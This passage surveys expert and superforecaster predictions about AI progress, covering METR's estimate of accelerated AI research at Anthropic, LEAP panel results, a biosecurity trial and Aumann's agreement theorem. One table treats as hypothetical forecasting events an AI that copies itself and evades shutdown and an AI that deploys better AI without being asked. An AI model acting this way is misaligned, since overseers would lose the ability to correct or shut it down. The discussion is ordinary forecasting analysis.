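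In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario assumes something like the research speed-up in the pilot's questions, so the survey can't show whether people disagree about that speed-up.

The groups hardly disagreed about how likely the rapid scenario was. On average, economists gave it a 14.0% chance and superforecasters 12.6%. The middle half of AI experts gave it between 5% and 20%, and the middle half of superforecasters between 5% and 15%.

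| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

Assuming that very capable AI arrives widens the gap between the AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for the late 2040s from 0.5 percentage points to 1.3. If the groups disagreed only about whether such AI would arrive, the assumption should narrow the gap. Their disagreement about what would happen in this rapid scenario has little effect on their overall forecasts because both groups think the scenario is unlikely.

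Even so, all three groups expect growth rates that the US has seen before. In the rapid scenario, economists and AI experts together forecast growth of around 4% a year by mid-century, about the same as US growth between 1951 and 1973. No group's median is close to the 30% that some researchers have discussed. Because growth compounds, the difference is still large by 2050. Karger and colleagues calculate from the economists' forecasts that the US economy would then be 25% larger with rapid AI progress than in the overall forecast.

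The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technology takes a long time to spread. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

Superforecasters expected especially slow adoption. Even in the rapid scenario, their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 33% of US work hours in 2050, compared with 60% for AI experts and 62% for economists. But superforecasters expected slightly more growth than economists did, so slow adoption can't be the only source of disagreement.

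### Separating disagreement about arrival from disagreement about effects

In a 2025 essay on growth forecasts, Tom Cunningham argued that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement about AI and how much from disagreement about economics. They used variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because it can be divided into parts that add up to the whole.

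Two imaginary forecasters illustrate the method. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance, and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance, and expects growth of 6% with it and 2.4% without it. Each is unsure of these growth figures, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise.

To isolate the disagreement about arrival, the method uses the same growth figures for both forecasters. The figure for each scenario is the average of their answers, weighted by how likely each forecaster thinks that scenario is. A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as B does, so A's 8% gets four times the weight of B's 6%, and the average is 7.6%. The average without rapid progress is 2.24%. With these shared figures, A's expected growth would be 0.4 × 7.6 + 0.6 × 2.24, or about 4.38%, and B's would be about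 2.78%. These differ only because A and B disagree about how likely rapid progress is. Their variance is the square of half the difference, or about 0.65.

The method isolates disagreement about effects by comparing A's and B's growth figures within each scenario (8% with 6%, and 2% with 2.4%). Weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, these differences contribute a variance of about 0.19. In this example, disagreement about arrival is therefore more than three times as large as disagreement about effects. The rest of the total variance, which is about 6.05, comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

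The real economists' forecasts look very different.

| Share of total variance in growth forecasts | Imaginary pair | Economists, 2025–29 | Economists, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about whether rapid progress happens | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario happens | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
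| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |

Among the economists, disagreement about effects was more than 50 times as large as disagreement about arrival. Similarly, disagreement about effects accounted for 31.1% of the variance in the AI experts' forecasts for the late 2040s, while disagreement about arrival accounted for 0.4%. But most of the variance in both groups came from each person's own uncertainty. A typical economist's uncertainty about future growth was wider than the spread of economists' best guesses.

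The result depends on how little growth the economists expect rapid AI progress to add. On average, their growth forecasts with and without rapid progress differ by only about one percentage point. One economist who gives rapid progress a 50% chance and another who gives it 10% would therefore differ by about 0.4 points in expected growth. If both believed that rapid progress meant 30% growth, they would differ by about 11 points, and nearly all of their disagreement would be about whether rapid progress will happen. Cunningham may therefore be closer to right about a wider debate that includes people in the AI industry who expect explosive growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the most extreme views of AI progress, and that the historical data shown in the survey may have kept forecasts close to past growth.

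The method also treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, because participants gave ranges only for their overall forecasts and for the rapid scenario. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the method counts that as a disagreement about effects. The economists did disagree about this, and the middle half of them put the probability of slow progress anywhere from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were close, at 2.0% and 2.6% in the late 2020s. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that disagreement over slow versus moderate progress accounts for only about a tenth of the disagreement the method attributes to effects, so the main finding still holds.

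A harder problem is that people may have imagined different kinds of AI when they read about the rapid scenario, as they did with the threefold acceleration in the pilot. One person might imagine AI that barely qualifies as rapid, and another AI that goes far beyond the description. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because those who departed from the description mostly made the same changes, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

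There is also some evidence that economic forecasts don't depend much on beliefs about AI. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-average chance forecast only slightly higher growth than the others. In February 2026, respondents to FRI's repeated panel, LEAP, thought rapid progress was more likely than this survey's participants did, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

### Why the two surveys found gaps of such different sizes

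The two surveys measured different things, so a difference of 1.3 points in growth can't be compared directly with an odds ratio of 44. In the pilot, people estimated the chance of extreme events. In the 2026 survey, the headline growth forecasts were people's middle estimates, which don't show how likely they thought extreme growth was. Two groups could both expect 4% growth while one thought 10% growth was quite possible and the other thought it almost impossible.

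Participants in the 2026 survey also gave the growth rate that they thought had a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded. For the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, the median answer was 9.3% among AI experts and 7.0% among superforecasters. The AI experts thought very fast growth was more likely, but the gap was still far smaller than in the pilot.

The experts were different too. The pilot's eight had researched AI or forecast its progress, while most of the experts in 2026 were economists, and the rest included AI policy researchers. The pilot also covered a shorter period. It asked whether progress would triple before 2029, while the 2026 survey asked about the economy up to mid-century, which is long enough for even slow adoption to finish. The pilot's participants may have doubted effects that they would have accepted over a longer period, though the superforecasters' low growth forecasts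 for the late 2040s suggest that more time alone wouldn't change their minds.

In both surveys, forecasters still disagreed substantially about the effects of AI when they assumed it would be faster or more capable. The 2026 survey is better evidence for this because it had more participants and a more exact method. Only the pilot directly compared experts' and superforecasters' views on a threefold acceleration, and its sample was tiny.

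### What the speed-up at Anthropic adds

In 2025, participants could only guess whether AI would speed up AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, offers the first detailed outside measurement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks working at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. They found that Anthropic's scores on an index of AI benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimates that the pace of improvement roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

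A year at twice the earlier pace produces two ordinary years of progress, which doesn't yet answer the pilot's question because the question requires six in two years. To reach six, Anthropic would need to work at four times the earlier pace in the next year, or at three times that pace throughout 2027 and 2028.

The baselines also differ. The pilot's question uses the average pace from 2018 to 2024, while METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress in 2024 and 2025. If AI was already improving 1.5 times as fast as the 2018 to 2024 average in that later period, doubling that pace would meet the threefold rate, but if it was improving more slowly, doubling would fall short. METR notes that an unusually slow earlier period could have made the recent acceleration look larger than it is.

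Benchmark scores also measure something different from effective compute, and no panel has judged the models' economic value. Anthropic is also only one company, and the speed-up across all developers was smaller, at 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The assessment does help show how capable AI has to be before it speeds up research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might. Yet METR tentatively attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Research apparently accelerated while people were still doing much of the critical work.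 The pilot's participants had imagined AI that outperformed or replaced researchers, and may not have considered how much progress could speed up before AI reached that level.

Researchers may have to become far more productive before overall progress speeds up much. Cotra calculates that if computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model where experiments and labor matter equally, their labor must become about four to nine times as productive. Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

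Under the same model, a person could expect AI to outperform human researchers and still doubt that progress would triple. In the earlier example, where computing power and algorithms contributed equally, algorithms had to improve five times as fast for progress to triple. That would require researchers' labor to become 25 times as productive, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra nevertheless thinks the gains could compound quickly.

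The doubling surprised some specialists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better versions of themselves.) Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so a forecaster who looked only at released models would have seen less acceleration.

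A doubling at one leading company makes a threefold acceleration before 2029 more plausible than it was when the pilot's superforecasters gave it an 8% chance. It is much weaker evidence about energy use, disasters or economic growth. Bot Mutiny notes that METR's figures cover benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and that METR considers the link to broader real-world capability uncertain. A superforecaster could accept every number in the assessment and still expect power stations, factories and regulators to change no faster than usual.

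## How forecasts moved between panel waves and after new results

The superforecasters in METR's pilot could only predict how they would respond to more capable AI. LEAP, FRI's repeated survey, records how forecasters responded as new models came out. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040. The superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much, and the gap between the groups fell by half.

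### What a repeated panel can show

In a repeated panel, FRI asks the same people the same question at different times, so it can follow each person's forecast instead of comparing one group with another. The results can show how forecasts changed while everyone was exposed to the same news, but they can't show that one member persuaded another.

Murphy and colleagues designed LEAP without teams or deliberation because debate in the 2022 tournament had mostly failed to resolve disagreements. Members answer five or six questions a month on their own. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

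Members can still compare their forecasts with everyone else's, because FRI publishes each wave's results, along with a summary of the written rationales and quotes from some of them. FRI released its paper on the first three waves on November 10, 2025, more than five months before it repeated a question. So before answering again, a superforecaster could have read that experts expected AI to matter more, and why. Nobody had to read the reports or reply to them, and it's unclear how many members did. A change between waves may be a response to other people's forecasts as well as to events.

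FRI also gives everyone the same background material and historical figures, which may make the groups' answers more alike. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces members' independence. For example, FRI told everyone that generative AI assisted with about 2% of US work hours. The researchers who estimated this later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%. If the original figure was too low, it could have lowered every group's forecast.

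### The first question FRI asked twice

The repeated question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Members gave the probability that AI's net impact by 2040 would reach each level from 5 to 10.

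A person's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probability the person gives to each. Someone who gives 50% to level 7, 30% to level 8 and 20% to level 9 has an expected level of 7.7. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first wave, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in April and May 2026.

| Mean expected level in 2040 | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
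|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap between them | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. By spring 2026, the superforecasters were almost exactly where the experts had been nine months earlier, but a gap remained because the experts had also moved up.

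Most people's answers changed little. Of those who answered both times, 74% ended within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. A whole level is a big change on a logarithmic scale, so it's odd that so many people fell by more than that while the averages were rising. Some may have read the news differently from everyone else, and others may have felt differently about a vague question on a different day. But random drift wouldn't explain why both averages rose. Regression to the mean also probably didn't cause the narrowing, because FRI defined the groups by profession and track record, not by their first answers.

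Within each group, forecasters still disagree about which level is most likely. The share of experts who picked technology of the century rose from 38% to 53%, so nearly half still preferred another level. In 2025, the superforecasters' most common choice was technology of the decade, with 38%. By 2026 it was technology of the century, with 43%, compared with 53% among the experts.

The experts' and superforecasters' average distributions were close, as were their expected levels. In the eighth wave, experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, while superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The distributions matter because people can share an expected level and still disagree about extremes. A person who is sure of level 8 and one who gives even odds to levels 6 and 10 both have an expected level of 8, though only the second thinks AI might rival the rise of humans.

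The public's forecasts hardly changed over the same nine months. The public can't serve as a control group for the specialists, though, because most people follow AI less closely and are less likely to have read FRI's reports. Either difference could explain why the specialists' forecasts rose more.

This is the clearest convergence in any of the exercises so far, and it happened without a debate. But the question is about AI's total impact on society by 2040. Forecasters could raise their answers because they expect faster AI research, faster economic growth, wider use or more harm. The result therefore isn't direct evidence that they now agree about acceleration.

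### Where the groups now match

Experts and superforecasters already agreed on much of what LEAP asked about in 2025. Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts from the first three waves in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. The groups showed no statistically significant difference on 69% of these forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. But the panel had only 60 superforecasters, so a modest real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

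The table gives median forecasts from later waves, along with the two largest differences that Murphy and colleagues describe from the early ones.

| Question | Asked | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 2025 | 20% | 8% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 2025 | 25% | 45% |
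| Capacity of the world's largest data centers, end of 2030 | Nov–Dec 2025 | 92 GW | 86 GW |
| Share of new hires at top technology companies with a year's experience or less, 2040 | Nov–Dec 2025 | 7.8% | 10% |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | Apr–May 2026 | 2030 | 2028 |
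| Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | Apr–May 2026 | 2050 | 2047 |
| AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | May–June 2026 | 62% | 70% |
| US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's release on safety grounds by 2030 | May–June 2026 | 50% | 50% |

The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, was about AI research and development. FRI designed it to explore the idea that AI could speed up its own improvement, though several questions were about the industry around that research. Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of data center capacity were statistically indistinguishable, and both were far above the 36 gigawatts in operation in 2024. They also nearly agreed on when three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion. Experts expected this by the end of 2032 and superforecasters by the end of 2033.

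Panel members sometimes gave similar forecasts for very different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that some attributed the data-center boom and high company valuations to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn much more without hiring anyone. Members from these two groups could forecast the same data-center capacity for 2030 and still expect very different things to follow.

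Forecasters can also agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. In the same wave, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A commenter on FRI's report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, and that earlier models had between them already solved three of the five that GPT-5.2 got right. The advance was therefore smaller than the score suggested, but the score still came years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

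Experts, superforecasters and the public also gave similarly low forecasts about mathematics. In 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported, found with Anthropic's Claude, came in November 2026, more than a year before that deadline. One such event can't show that 10% was too low, but no group had thought it likely. Some forecasters gave low odds because the prize committee must wait at least two years after publication before making an award. Others doubted that AI could do the mathematics, including a mathematician who wrote that current AI seemed unable to do this sort of creative work at all.

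### Where superforecasters expect faster progress

Superforecasters usually expect slower progress than experts do, but they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks sooner. METR measures task length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037.

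The disagreement appears only after 2026, since both groups expected tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of that year. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still running, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, just short of both groups' forecasts for the end of December.

Both groups' dates for eight-hour tasks now look late. One LEAP expert had inferred from METR's results that task length was growing fourfold to tenfold a year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate probably lay in that range. Even at fourfold a year, task length would rise from 3.1 to 8 hours in about eight months, around the start of 2027. For the experts' median of 2030 to be right, growth would have to slow sharply.

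It is unclear why the usual order reversed. Superforecasters may be more willing to extrapolate when a benchmark has a clear, well-measured trend, and more cautious when progress depends on regulators, customers and city streets. Their forecasts for driverless cars fit that explanation, but their forecasts for AI-discovered drugs were well above the experts', even though drugs must also pass trials and win regulators' approval.

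The two groups' median forecasts for AGI differed by only three years. FRI defined AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. The experts' uncertainty about the date was far wider than the gap between the groups. If it happened this century, they gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 25% chance that it would come after 2065.

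### Where gaps remain

The largest early disagreement was about how fast driverless cars could spread. Both sides agreed that the cars worked. Experts with high forecasts pointed out that Waymo, a driverless taxi company, was more than doubling in size every year and that each new car supplied data for improving the rest. Those with low forecasts answered that the technology needs tuning for each region, even for individual intersections, so success in Phoenix doesn't carry over easily to Boston.

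The groups also still disagree about how much rapid AI progress would change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. Superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but by a smaller margin. The groups agreed, however, that rapid progress would raise the value of AI to its users. Both expected the average American chatbot user to want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress was rapid.

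According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's superforecasters were slightly more likely than its experts to expect AI to cause a serious accident or attack by 2050. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035.

AI experts and superforecasters ended the 2022 tournament furthest apart on the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. In 2026, the median LEAP expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly through 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. FRI's summary of the wave gives these figures only for experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters have moved closer to them.

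### A share of votes reported as a probability

In LEAP's first wave, FRI also asked directly about the speed of AI progress, but the answers are hard to interpret. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI finishes years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. When FRI published the results, it reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

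The survey actually asked members to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the reported results didn't match this question, and the blogger titotal raised it with FRI. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal distinguishes the probability that progress will be rapid, the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who will choose it. FRI asked for the share, but described it in a footnote as the probability that a scenario would be the panel's most common choice, and reported it in the text as the probability that the scenario would happen.

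The chance that a panel chooses "rapid" can differ a lot from the chance of rapid progress. In titotal's example, a person thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% likely if it doesn't, so the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

The same arithmetic works for vote shares. Suppose 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" in a world where progress was rapid, and 20% would in a world where it wasn't. FRI scored answers by their squared error, which rewards people for giving the average of those two shares, weighted by how likely they think each world is. For an expert who privately gave rapid progress a 23% chance, the best answer would again be 36%. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would privately give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Another expert, who trusted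 the panel to be unanimous and right, would answer 23% if they privately gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

Nobody knows how many members did this calculation, and titotal suspects that few did. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and it didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it.

FRI corrected the report. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario, and 28% the slow one. The researchers defended the format by saying that they can score it in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger added that the format separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what that person expects other experts to conclude. He also argued that the error didn't affect the report's main findings, which rest on many other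 questions, and titotal accepted that this was fair.

That defense works for measuring accuracy, but we can't tell from the original question how likely experts thought rapid progress was. FRI could have measured both by following titotal's suggestion to ask people for their own probability and then add a scorable question about the panel. The later AGI question avoids part of the problem because it plainly asks for a probability. But it is still about whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, so a low answer could reflect doubts about the panel as well as doubts about AI.

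Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. In the slow one, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, which many experts might consider fast. Forecasters who expected less than that still had to predict votes for "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". A vote for "slow" therefore means only that, of the three scenarios, the slow one was closest to what happened.

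### Biological risk after a laboratory trial

In LEAP, months of mixed news came between the two forecasts. Another FRI study, on biological risk rather than acceleration, gave forecasters one specific result to respond to. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before and after a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site.

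The trial tested whether chatbots help beginners do laboratory work relevant to making a virus. It gave 153 beginners eight weeks, the necessary materials and minimal instructions. Some could use only the internet, while others also had AI models, a few of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

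The forecasters had expected much more. Their median prediction was that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 16% and 8%, and virologists were furthest off, with 40% and 30%. But the groups were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

Before the results came out, the forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The middle half of the answers also covered a much narrower range.

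FRI showed respondents the trial's results and each other's forecasts together, and either could have narrowed the range. Someone who had forecast 1% might lower their estimate after learning that AI had barely helped the novices, or after learning that most of the others were well below 1%. Parry and colleagues suggest that both contributed, but nobody received one without the other, so the design doesn't show how much each did.

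The directions of the changes don't show why the range narrowed. A disappointing result for AI gives most people a reason to lower their forecasts, which is consistent with the 26 who did. The nine who raised theirs might have started very low and been drawn toward the group, or they might have changed their minds during the three months for an unrelated reason. Losing the 12 people who didn't return could also have narrowed the range if their forecasts were unusually extreme.

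To separate the causes, FRI could have randomly assigned respondents to see only the trial's results, only the other forecasts, both, or neither. Each group would have had only about 19 of the 77 respondents, probably too few to measure a change in forecasts that differed so much at the start.

The result changed forecasts of an outbreak much less than forecasts of whether novices could carry out the whole procedure for making a virus. An outbreak also depends on whether anyone tries, whether the virus spreads and how governments respond, and the trial measured none of these.

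## Why people who understood each other still disagreed

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that, under certain conditions, two rational people who know each other's probabilities can't go on holding different ones. The skeptics and concerned participants in FRI's 2023 collaboration seem to have kept different ones. After they had discussed each other's forecasts for eight weeks, the odds implied by their medians still differed 208-fold, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. The best-supported explanations are that the groups started from different assumptions and put little trust in each other's reasoning. Their discussions also produced few new facts. Social motives may have played a part, but nobody measured them.

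### When people cannot agree to disagree

The theorem concerns two people who share a prior, meaning the probability a person holds before considering the evidence at hand. Each then sees some private evidence and forms a new probability. If the new probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

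Aumann gives the example of a coin that may be biased. Two people, here called Ana and Ben, both start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. From that starting point, someone who has seen *h* heads in *n* tosses should put the probability of heads on the next toss at (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ana gets heads, so her probability is 2/3, and Ben gets tails, so his is 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw. Both now know that there was one head and one tail, so both move to 1/2.

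Agreement takes longer if neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin. Suppose Ana has seen three heads in four tosses, which also gives 2/3, and Ben again reports 1/3. If Ben tossed once, their combined record is three heads in five tosses, and the right answer is 4/7. If he tossed four times and got one head, the right answer is 1/2. Ana has to choose a number in between. Ben learns a little more about what she saw from her new number, and she learns a little more from his reply. By the theorem, they can keep exchanging numbers until the numbers match.

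The proof starts with the set of possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open. Ana's private evidence divides this set into cases, and her probability must be the same in every case, because otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge. Her probability therefore equals the average over the whole set. The same is true of Ben's, although his evidence divides the set differently. Since they share a prior, they calculate the same average.

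Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as another of Aumann's examples shows. There are four equally likely states of the world, and some event happens in states 1 and 4. Ana learns only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. Ben learns only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, Ana's probability for the event is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. But Ben can't be sure that Ana knows his number, because he can't rule out state 3, in which she wouldn't know whether it was 1/3 or 1.

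Ana and Ben would end up agreeing if they said their numbers aloud. When Ben says 1/3, Ana learns that the state isn't 4. If she then repeats 1/2, Ben learns that the state isn't 3, because in state 3 she would now say 0. He then moves to 1/2 too.

FRI's participants had weeks or months to exchange numbers and reasons, so ignorance of each other's forecasts is unlikely to be the main reason they still disagreed. But the theorem also requires people to share a prior and to trust each other to reason correctly and report honest probabilities. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* adds that whatever prevents people from sharing their data can also prevent them from making their honest estimates common knowledge. In real disputes, several of these conditions may fail at once.

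### Different starting points

The two groups in 2023 used different reference classes, the sets of past cases a forecaster uses to set a starting probability. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from what has often happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Humans contributed to the extinction of large mammals on most continents, so on this view humanity's prospects are grim once AI becomes much more capable than people.

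Participants could reason from how humans treat other species and still reach opposite conclusions. Teshi, a concerned participant, expected an AI far more capable than people to shape the planet to its own aims, much as humans now shape it more than other mammals do. Blake, a skeptic, asked who would bother to hunt down every last cockroach on Earth, when most of them live nowhere near people.

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

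They also broke the problem into steps in opposite ways. The skeptics listed the things that would all have to happen for humanity to die out, an approach Teshi called "default-success". The concerned group listed the things that would all have to happen for humanity to survive, which was a "default-failure" approach. This choice can change the estimate enormously. If someone lists five steps to extinction and gives each a 50% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the probability of extinction is about 3%. Someone who instead lists five steps to survival, also at 50% each, gets about a 3% chance of survival and a 97% chance of extinction.

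Each person's arithmetic is correct, but someone who drew up both lists would have probabilities that added up to 6% instead of 100%. The lists must have left out other routes to extinction or survival, or some of the steps must be more likely than 50%. Checking a forecast against the opposite list is an easy way to catch this, though nothing in the published account suggests that FRI asked participants to do it.

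Wesley, another concerned participant, thought that having several plausible reference classes should at least cast doubt on very confident starting points. Even if a skeptic gave the comparison with other species only a 2% chance of being the right guide, and thought it implied a 50% risk, that possibility alone would contribute one percentage point to their forecast, while the median skeptic's whole forecast was 0.12%. A skeptic could answer that anyone can invent an alarming comparison, and that a forecaster who gave each one a 2% weight would be alarmed about far too many things.

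The same difference affected forecasts of growth. Wesley's summary of the skeptics' case included the argument that many reference classes point strongly against transformative growth. Pascal, also in the concerned group, argued that base rates aren't very helpful if AI is transformative enough to produce growth of 15% a year.

People with different priors can keep disagreeing even when they agree completely about new evidence. Suppose both groups saw evidence they considered ten times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the median skeptic would go from 0.12% to 1.2%, and the median concerned participant from 20% to 71%. Their odds would still differ by a factor of 208, and the gap in percentage points would have more than tripled.

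If the groups differed only in their priors, each possible event should change both groups' odds by about the same factor. The 2023 participants said what they would forecast if various things happened by 2030, so we can test this by calculating the factors from the medians that Rosenberg and colleagues report.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group's odds of catastrophe, if yes compared with if no | Skeptics' odds, if yes compared with if no |
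|---|---|---|
| AI writes and deploys better AI without being asked | 1.6 times as high | 2.1 times as high |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown | 1.1 times as high | 10 times as high |
| Median superforecaster's extinction forecast reaches 5% | 1.9 times as high | 50 times as high |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | Divided by 7.5 | Unchanged |
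| Most people who have thought carefully about it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | Divided by 15 | Unchanged |

The factors are rough because they come from rough medians. The groups would respond similarly to AI writing better AI, which fits an explanation based on priors alone, but the other rows don't fit it. Skeptics would respond much more strongly than the concerned group to a demonstration of dangerous abilities, and only the concerned group would respond to a theoretical advance or to alignment researchers becoming less worried. The two groups had different priors and also disagreed about what should count as evidence.

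### Must reasonable people share a prior?

As Aumann describes it, the economist John Harsanyi's view is that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities, so every difference in their probabilities should come from a difference in information. The opposing view is that the laws of probability govern how a person's beliefs fit together and how they should change, but not which beliefs the person should start with. Two people could then start with different beliefs, reason perfectly, and still disagree.

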